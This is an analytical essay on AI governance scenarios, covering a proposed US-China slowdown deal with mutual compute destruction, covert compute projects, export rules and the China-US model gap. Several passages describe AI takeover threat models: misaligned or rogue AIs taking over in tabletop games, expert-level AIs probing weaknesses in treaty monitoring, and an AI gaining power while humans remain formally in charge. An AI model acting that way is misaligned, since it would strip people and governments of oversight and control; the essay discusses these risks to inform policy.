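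A frightening event could persuade both governments at once to slow AI development. Kokotajlo says that in quite a few of his team's roughly 100 exercises, the two countries agreed to shut down AI, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

The deal could also come too late because AI might fully automate AI research first. Kokotajlo's median forecast was that this would happen by the end of 2028, a few months before the deal in the scenario. He now wishes AI 2040 had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. For example, the government could require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, down from perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%.

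He expects that China would catch up only a little, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. This version seems quicker and also more credible, since China could see that the United States had already given something up.

### The chips nobody can find

AI 2040 predicts that inspectors would trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the rest.

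The scenario assumes that the world has compute equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the remaining 1.5% would still equal about 3 million. The 200 million figure is plausible. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in January 2026. Reaching 200 million three years later would require a doubling about every ten months, which is slower than the seven-month doubling time that the research group Epoch AI has estimated.

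In a side branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project beneath a hydroelectric power station. The project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's compute. This is less than the 1.5% that inspectors fail to trace worldwide. Many of those untraced chips would belong to small owners or be outside China, and a covert project would have to collect them, power them and keep them secret.

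At one point Alexander uses 98.5% as the share of China's own chips that inspectors can trace, which makes the figures less consistent. If China has 8% of the world's compute, the untraced 1.5% of China's share is only 240,000 H100-equivalents. To reach 500,000, China would need chips that aren't in its official total, and the project in the scenario does rely on smuggled chips.

AI 2040 calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage, mainly because AI research depends heavily on compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the project under the power station has.

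A rough calculation shows how sensitive this estimate is. The authors think that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Suppose that ten times less compute makes it about five times slower, and that legal projects could reach superintelligence in one year. The table shows how long a covert project would take, depending on whether its compute is compared with all the compute in AI research or with one company's 20 million H100-equivalents.

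| Size of covert project | Compared with all AI research | Compared with one large company |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | 41 years | 13 years |
| 3 million H100-equivalents | 12 years | 4 years |

Three of the four results are longer than a decade. But if China managed to gather all 3 million and a single large company is the right comparison, the project could finish before the second pause.

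A covert project would also benefit from everything the legal projects publish. This is one reason "AI 2040" argues that progress should come from compute, which a covert project can't copy, and that model weights should not be released. A project that stole an AI that outperforms top experts could skip most of the work, because getting from there to superintelligence takes only about two months at the scenario's default speed.

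An unexpected new algorithm could also shorten the estimate. A reply posted under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that big leaps in AI design that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. That record may not hold for a covert project, which might have very capable AIs looking for such a leap. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the model a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions about it.

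Kokotajlo adds that people who fear covert projects should fear the present race even more, because if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's largest companies could probably do it in months. This is a good argument for preferring a deal to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal would be safe.

### Giving a rival the power to destroy your chips

If the deal collapsed in 2033, both countries would have far more compute than in 2029 and could race much faster. AI 2040 therefore proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), in which each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. The aim is for a collapse to return the world to roughly where it was before the deal.

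AI 2040 suggests two ways to enforce the deal and recommends using both. New American chips would work only while they kept receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, the staff would presumably destroy the chips before the rival's troops arrived.

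A country could get round the codes by hacking the chips, but moving a data centre out of Mongolia would be much harder. Both methods would do enormous economic damage but kill few people, whereas Chinese missiles aimed at data centres near Washington could start a world war.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that under MAIM, states will threaten sabotage whether or not they have an agreement. MACD, by contrast, is part of a treaty, and each country deliberately makes its own data centres easy to destroy.

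One critic can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada were chosen mainly because the United States could easily invade it. Kokotajlo replies that another country could host them instead. He thinks many governments would want the money, as well as the influence they would gain from being able to seize the chips.

The arrangement gets harder with a third power. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Forethought points out that the United States could then no longer stop Europe by itself. It would have to rely on China, which might be working with Europe, to destroy the other data centres.

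### How stockpiled compute could make a collapse worse

Davidson's main objection is that Plan A spends ten years building up the compute that would make an intelligence explosion most dangerous. He compares this to holding a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood.

In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so each hundredfold increase makes it 25 times faster, and the two together make it about 600 times faster.

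| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 600 | about 14 hours |

The last row extrapolates a rule of thumb very far. Some experiments and training runs might take days no matter how many chips a company had. But even a two-week intelligence explosion would leave governments almost no time to respond.

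Banned algorithms would also build up, because companies would publish ideas that the governments judged too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could use all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and a government that feared one of them was about to do so would be tempted to start one first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly increase the risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, the stockpile could greatly increase that risk.

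### Why the injured country might do nothing

MACD is meant to solve this problem by destroying the stockpile, but Davidson sees several ways it could fail. A country might not notice a violation for a few days, especially if the cheating country had millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheating country could disable the codes in advance and fly in troops to defend its data centres. It might copy its new AI elsewhere before losing the data centres. He suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres, and training AIs everywhere to refuse to help anyone defeat the monitoring.

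He worries most that if one country broke the deal, the other would decide not to act. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would also deter a country from carrying out the threat behind MACD. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own.

Besides the data centres, China would have to destroy the chip factories and robots that would let the cheating side rebuild quickly, and it would have to expect the United States to do the same. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

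Destroying the compute that MACD threatens would weaken China relative to the United States. Each country keeps a reserve that MACD doesn't threaten, in the same proportions as before the deal, so China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge but sees this as an advantage, because it would stop countries from destroying chips over a tariff. He thinks a country would still act if it saw a great enough danger, and that if it didn't act, the danger was probably modest. He imagines a new American president who announces, after real progress on alignment, that superintelligence is now safe. Other countries have doubts, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck the world economy, so the United States goes ahead. He thinks this would still be better than the present race, because everyone would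 have had several more years to prepare.

An example shows the weakness in this reply. Suppose a country rates domination by a rival or a rogue AI at −100, and the loss of its own AI industry at −20. It should destroy its rival's chips only if doing so would lower the chance of the first outcome by more than 20 percentage points. If its economy came to depend on AI so much that the loss rated −50, the threshold would rise to 50 points. The country could then rationally tolerate a very large risk. The threat against cheating would therefore become harder to believe in the same years that the stockpile made a collapse more dangerous.

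Davidson suggests having highly reliable AIs destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin both economies, and the AIs would need this power before anyone had fully solved alignment.

### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which countries stop building data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, a country that wanted more chips would need a long time to build them.

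Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it, but gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for preferring more compute:

- Governments can destroy chips, but they can't uninvent an algorithm.
- New kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones.
- Safer AI may need more compute. If a safe design needed ten times as much, a country whose compute was growing quickly could soon afford it.
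- Without new data centres, the economy would grow much less.

Davidson agrees that compute has big advantages for safety. Companies with plenty of it can use large models that reason in words people can read, but a shortage may lead them to use more efficient models whose reasoning is unreadable. Software is also easier for a covert project to steal, though companies could reduce this problem by favouring algorithms that work only on very large clusters.

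He would still start by limiting hardware because that decision is easier to reverse. Governments that regretted the limit could build more chips, but reversing a huge buildup would mean destroying something extremely valuable. This is a good argument about chips, but it doesn't apply to algorithms, because nobody could undo progress in software if it turned out to be the more dangerous route.

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter estimated that heavy limits on the supply of compute could often provide 15 to 30 years of extra time by themselves. In roughly two of the team's games based on Plan A, however, players restricted the compute that companies could use for AI development without finding out what the companies did with it. The players made little progress on alignment because few people could work with the AIs. A new government then lifted the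 limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a slowdown needs a way to use the extra time for safety research as well as limits on compute.

### Who decides what is dangerous

The plan has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying chips, but hardly any for settling disagreements before they reach the point of destroying chips. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that could let AIs keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it because an AI could change after passing its safety tests. Chinese regulators think it's fine. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

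The blog post critical of *AI 2040* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Its author argues that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling every dispute by force, and that few would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would be resolved. The plan's lack of a procedure for resolving them may also be hard to fix, because the United States and China could deadlock if only they vote, and neither would want to give another country the deciding vote.

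A Plan A author replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even without one, countries would be better off than they are now if they could see each other's research and had a last resort. That is probably true once countries have signed, but the objection is mainly that they wouldn't sign.

As with MAIM, it's unclear what would justify using MACD, because experts often disagree about how dangerous a research project is. A country might also use MACD for reasons unrelated to that danger. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips.

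Kokotajlo's greatest concern is that regulators will approve an AI that is more dangerous than they realise. MACD can't help if nobody sees the danger. He thinks this is most likely in the first years of the deal, when regulators have the least experience. He expects published research to help because outside experts can challenge the regulators' decisions. He says people who consider even this too risky should support Plan S.

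### Terms that Washington might refuse

The United States would have to publish its companies' most valuable research, let China switch off America's newest chips and accept a much smaller lead in compute. American politicians would find any of these concessions hard to defend.

China might demand even more. One critic discussed in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks China would accept equality in AI but refuse a treaty that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz concedes that if the critic is right, there may be no terms both countries would accept, unless the United States got a lot in return or the situation became desperate. But he notes that peace treaties often include concessions that seemed impossible until the two sides signed them.

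Kokotajlo says the exact terms are open to negotiation. He also thinks the United States would give up less than it seems by publishing its research, because Chinese intelligence has probably stolen much of it already. But an American president might struggle to defend a treaty with that argument.

Some Americans would object to the monitoring itself. According to the same blog post, governments could read almost everything that people and businesses did with AI. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a tiny share of the total, would come with a guarantee that nobody stored users' data. The Plan A author answered that the plan would still work if far more of the world's AI use were private, and that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI. But a government could accept the monitoring and quietly drop the privacy rules,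 and MACD has no penalty for doing so.

### A stronger China if the deal fails

An American official might worry more about the deal ending early than about its terms. By then, China would have learned everything American companies had published and would probably have caught up in chip technology. If neither country carried out MACD, China would also keep its much larger share of the world's compute. Forethought considers it very plausible that China would then win a new race, because it has the stronger industry.

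If both countries carried out MACD, the United States would regain its tenfold lead in compute but not its lead in algorithms. It would therefore have a strong reason to want MACD to work, while China would have a reason to let it fail. This could make an American government reluctant to sign, because the deal would rely on China to destroy its own advantage.

Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship, but he still thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. He would like a version that keeps the balance of AI power closer to today's. That version would win support in Washington more easily, but China would gain much less by signing it.

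## Whether governments behave as the forecasts assume

*AI 2040* depends on the US government wanting a slowdown and the Chinese government fearing that it will lose. *AI 2027* depends on China racing and staying within months of the leader, while the US government tightens its chip controls, takes charge of the AI companies and refuses to stop. By December 2026, both governments had done enough for some of these assumptions to be checked.

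### Whether China is racing

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Kritik Bakis reposted from the magazine Foreign Affairs, treats China's intentions as an open question. It is by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems in the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate later. The answers combine into eight possible worlds:

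| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, and China races | A struggle to get there first | Powerful AI spreads quickly, so defences matter most |
| Superintelligence, but China doesn't race | The United States leads alone and can afford to slow down | The United States has a brief lead |
| AI levels off, and China races | A long contest in research | A contest to spread products abroad |
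| AI levels off, and China doesn't race | A comfortable American lead | A contest over deployment, as with 5G |

Only the first of these worlds looks much like the forecast in *Situational Awareness*, and it is the one where Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project.

China's public plans prioritise AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are only moderate evidence of China's actual priorities, because a secret superintelligence programme could exist alongside them.

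China's spending doesn't look like an all-out race either. The trillion-yuan plan that Harris and Harris cited is worth roughly $140 billion over five years, or $28 billion a year. They put American cloud companies' infrastructure spending at $300 billion for 2025. Chinese companies spend their own money too, but they would have to spend a great deal to close that gap.

China also shows little sign of merging its AI companies, which it begins to do in *AI 2027*. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have each released competing models and published the weights for anyone to download. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop its companies from giving their best work to the Americans. Publishing makes more sense for a country that wants its technology used everywhere.

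Chinese diplomacy is consistent with this. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The organization would give China influence over the rules, but the proposal is little evidence of how fast China wants to develop AI.

The main difficulty with this evidence is that China might be putting adoption first because it lacks the chips to do anything else. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. *AI 2027* put China's share at 12% for mid-2026. With a seventh of the United States' chips, a Chinese leader who badly wanted to race to superintelligence might well choose the same policies as one who didn't care about it.

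Chinese companies also seem to be racing, even if their government isn't. In Moonshot's own tests, its Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with the leading American models (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The government could also change course, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence first. So even if the forecasts are wrong about China in 2026, they may still be right about how it would act once superintelligence arrives.

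Whether either country races also depends on how fast AI improves. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five futures, which differ mainly in whether AI automates its own research and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. In "Plateau", companies run short of good training data, and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. Talk of an AI arms race fades because officials decide that AI won't give anyone a decisive military edge. In "Big AI", progress continues, but China falls behind because it lacks hardware, and a few American companies dominate.

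"Plateau" has already been wrong about the speed of AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, and the computing capacity added each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. "Big AI" is right about China's hardware, but the best Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than you would expect from a country with a tenth of the world's compute.

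### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the best closed models. The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries. Raschka takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it.

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it widened daily because no better open model came out. Kimi was 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could already use it through Moonshot's own service. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

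Epoch AI estimates that the lag in cybersecurity is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese, as the top open-weight model in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on an index of hacking skills. OpenAI's models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

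Part of the difference is timing, since Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. But open models also seem to be relatively weak at hacking. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index in early 2026.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was four months behind on short hacking tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models may therefore be further behind at long, independent work than at answering hard questions, although AISI has few such simulations. CAISI,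 the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models in cybersecurity.

Developers can also lower a model's hacking score deliberately. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on one test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

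The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that combined 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that some developers, deliberately or not, train their models to do well on the public tests. If so, three months could be too low.

*AI 2027* put China about six months behind in mid-2026. That was close to the gap AISI measured for hacking and somewhat longer than Epoch AI's general figure. The forecast did well here, particularly since the real gap stayed small without the merged national effort it predicted. In the scenario, China narrows the gap to less than six months only by stealing a model.

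These figures compare public models, but a lead in the forecasts, such as OpenBrain's, depends on what a company has internally. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company used its best model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waited only one month, a public gap of three months would be a real gap of six.

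Raschka's method also shows only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to catch up. The best closed model scored 368 in December, so Kimi was 31 points behind. American companies had gained those 31 points in about three months. If Moonshot improves half as fast, it will need about six months to gain them.

A lead of three to seven months is too short for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a six-month pause for safety would use up most or all of it if China kept going at the same speed. But if Chinese companies stay close mainly by copying American advances, an American slowdown would slow them too. The measured gap fits both possibilities equally well, because a fast imitator and a nearly equal competitor can have the same score.

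### A rule against renting chips

The assumption that Washington would tighten export controls has held up fairly well. American rules had already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main terms, which took effect on 19 November:

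- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent.
- The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that regulators use to rate chips. That is equal to roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
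- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The threshold is strict. According to MIRI's draft treaty, 760 H100s would take about two weeks to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and frontier companies train on clusters more than a hundred times larger.

It is less clear how much this will widen the gap. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that releases a model two months behind the frontier would be eight months behind just before its next release if its releases are six months apart, and 14 months behind if they are a year apart. But another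 Chinese company could release a better model in the meantime.

Sullivan and Feldman think the value of chip controls depends on why catching up is easy. The controls still buy time if Chinese companies mostly imitate American models or steal the methods, but they become nearly useless if China can build good enough chips of its own.

American policy has also been less steady than the forecasts suggest. The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced. This change removed the export category for AI model weights, which both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* treat as the most dangerous thing China could obtain. Companies can still protect their weights, and laws against theft still apply, but a government preparing for the scenario in *AI 2027* would probably have kept some export control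 on them.

The official language is closer to the forecasts. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, announced the rule as a limit on access to "super intelligence" chips and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The statement shows that senior officials were involved, but not that they expect an intelligence explosion, since it uses "super intelligence" to describe ordinary AI chips.

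### A gatekeeper instead of a national project

Nothing like Aschenbrenner's project or the merged OpenBrain existed in December 2026. The closest was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency. It combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research, but it leaves the AI companies in private hands.

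The leading American companies are also closer together than in *AI 2027*. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 169, 169 and 166 on Epoch AI's general index. A president who wanted a national project would have to merge three strong companies, whereas in the scenario the government takes compute from companies already well behind OpenBrain. Sullivan and Feldman add that a single national champion would bring little security if rivals could quickly copy what it built. Aschenbrenner would answer that the project's purpose is to prevent that copying.

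The US government has instead begun to act as a gatekeeper for advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that one bill in Congress, which would require government approval before an advanced model is released, would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

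Three such bills were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

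The last of these comes closest to a slowdown, because it would give the government a legal way to control the pace of frontier development. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the time in *AI 2027* between the theft of Agent-2 and the first superintelligence in the slowdown ending.

All three could also fail. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House of Representatives.

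Requiring approval before release could also fail to slow AI development, because a government that checks only the models companies want to release could miss an intelligence explosion completely. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous period comes while OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally for research, before any release. Evaluators inside the companies would have a much better chance of seeing an intelligence explosion.

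### Calls for restraint and binding acts

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, one of several international appeals about AI that month. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

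Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control.

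| Step | Legal force | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| American rule on remote access to chips | Binding | Suppliers of compute to Chinese companies |
| Bills on frontier AI | None yet | American developers, if Congress passes one |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Its signatories |
| Guterres's global framework | An appeal | Nobody yet |
| Manchester Compact | A proposal | Nobody yet |

The only binding measure in this table is meant to slow a rival. The American government behaves in roughly the same way in *AI 2027*, where it tightens chip controls and turns down every pause. Little can be inferred from the missing signatures, though, because the Paris Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and refusing it is quite different from refusing a slowdown. The main test of the scenario is how Washington would answer a Chinese offer for both countries to stop, and responses to a voluntary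 declaration aren't evidence of that.

None of the three appeals is for slower frontier development. Burnham comes closest, because a serious rule that humans must direct AI's improvement would stop a company from handing all its research to AI. But a government could satisfy such a rule by having an official sign off on whatever the AI proposed. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gets most of its power while people are still formally in charge.

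US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement matters for crisis stability, but it doesn't limit the AI systems either country can train, and neither had to give up anything it was planning to do.

One ending of CFG's "Plateau" suggests another route to cooperation. An American company publishes the weights of a capable AI agent, and researchers break its protections against misuse within months. Criminals then use the agent to attack businesses and local governments around the world. In response, the United States, the European Union and China pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

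A law restricting the publication of open models seems more plausible after 2026. AISI points out that nobody can recall an open model or stop users from removing its safeguards. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 worked out how to break into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Criminals threaten both governments, so each could see the benefit of such a law without trusting the other's intentions. But the law would not restrict development. It might even speed up a race, because Chinese companies that could no longer publish their best models would have more reason to work in secret.

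Public opinion favours a slower pace more than official policy does. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But the question combined safety with data security, and it didn't test whether people would accept falling behind China. An American president who wanted a slowdown could cite such polls, but opponents would bring up China.
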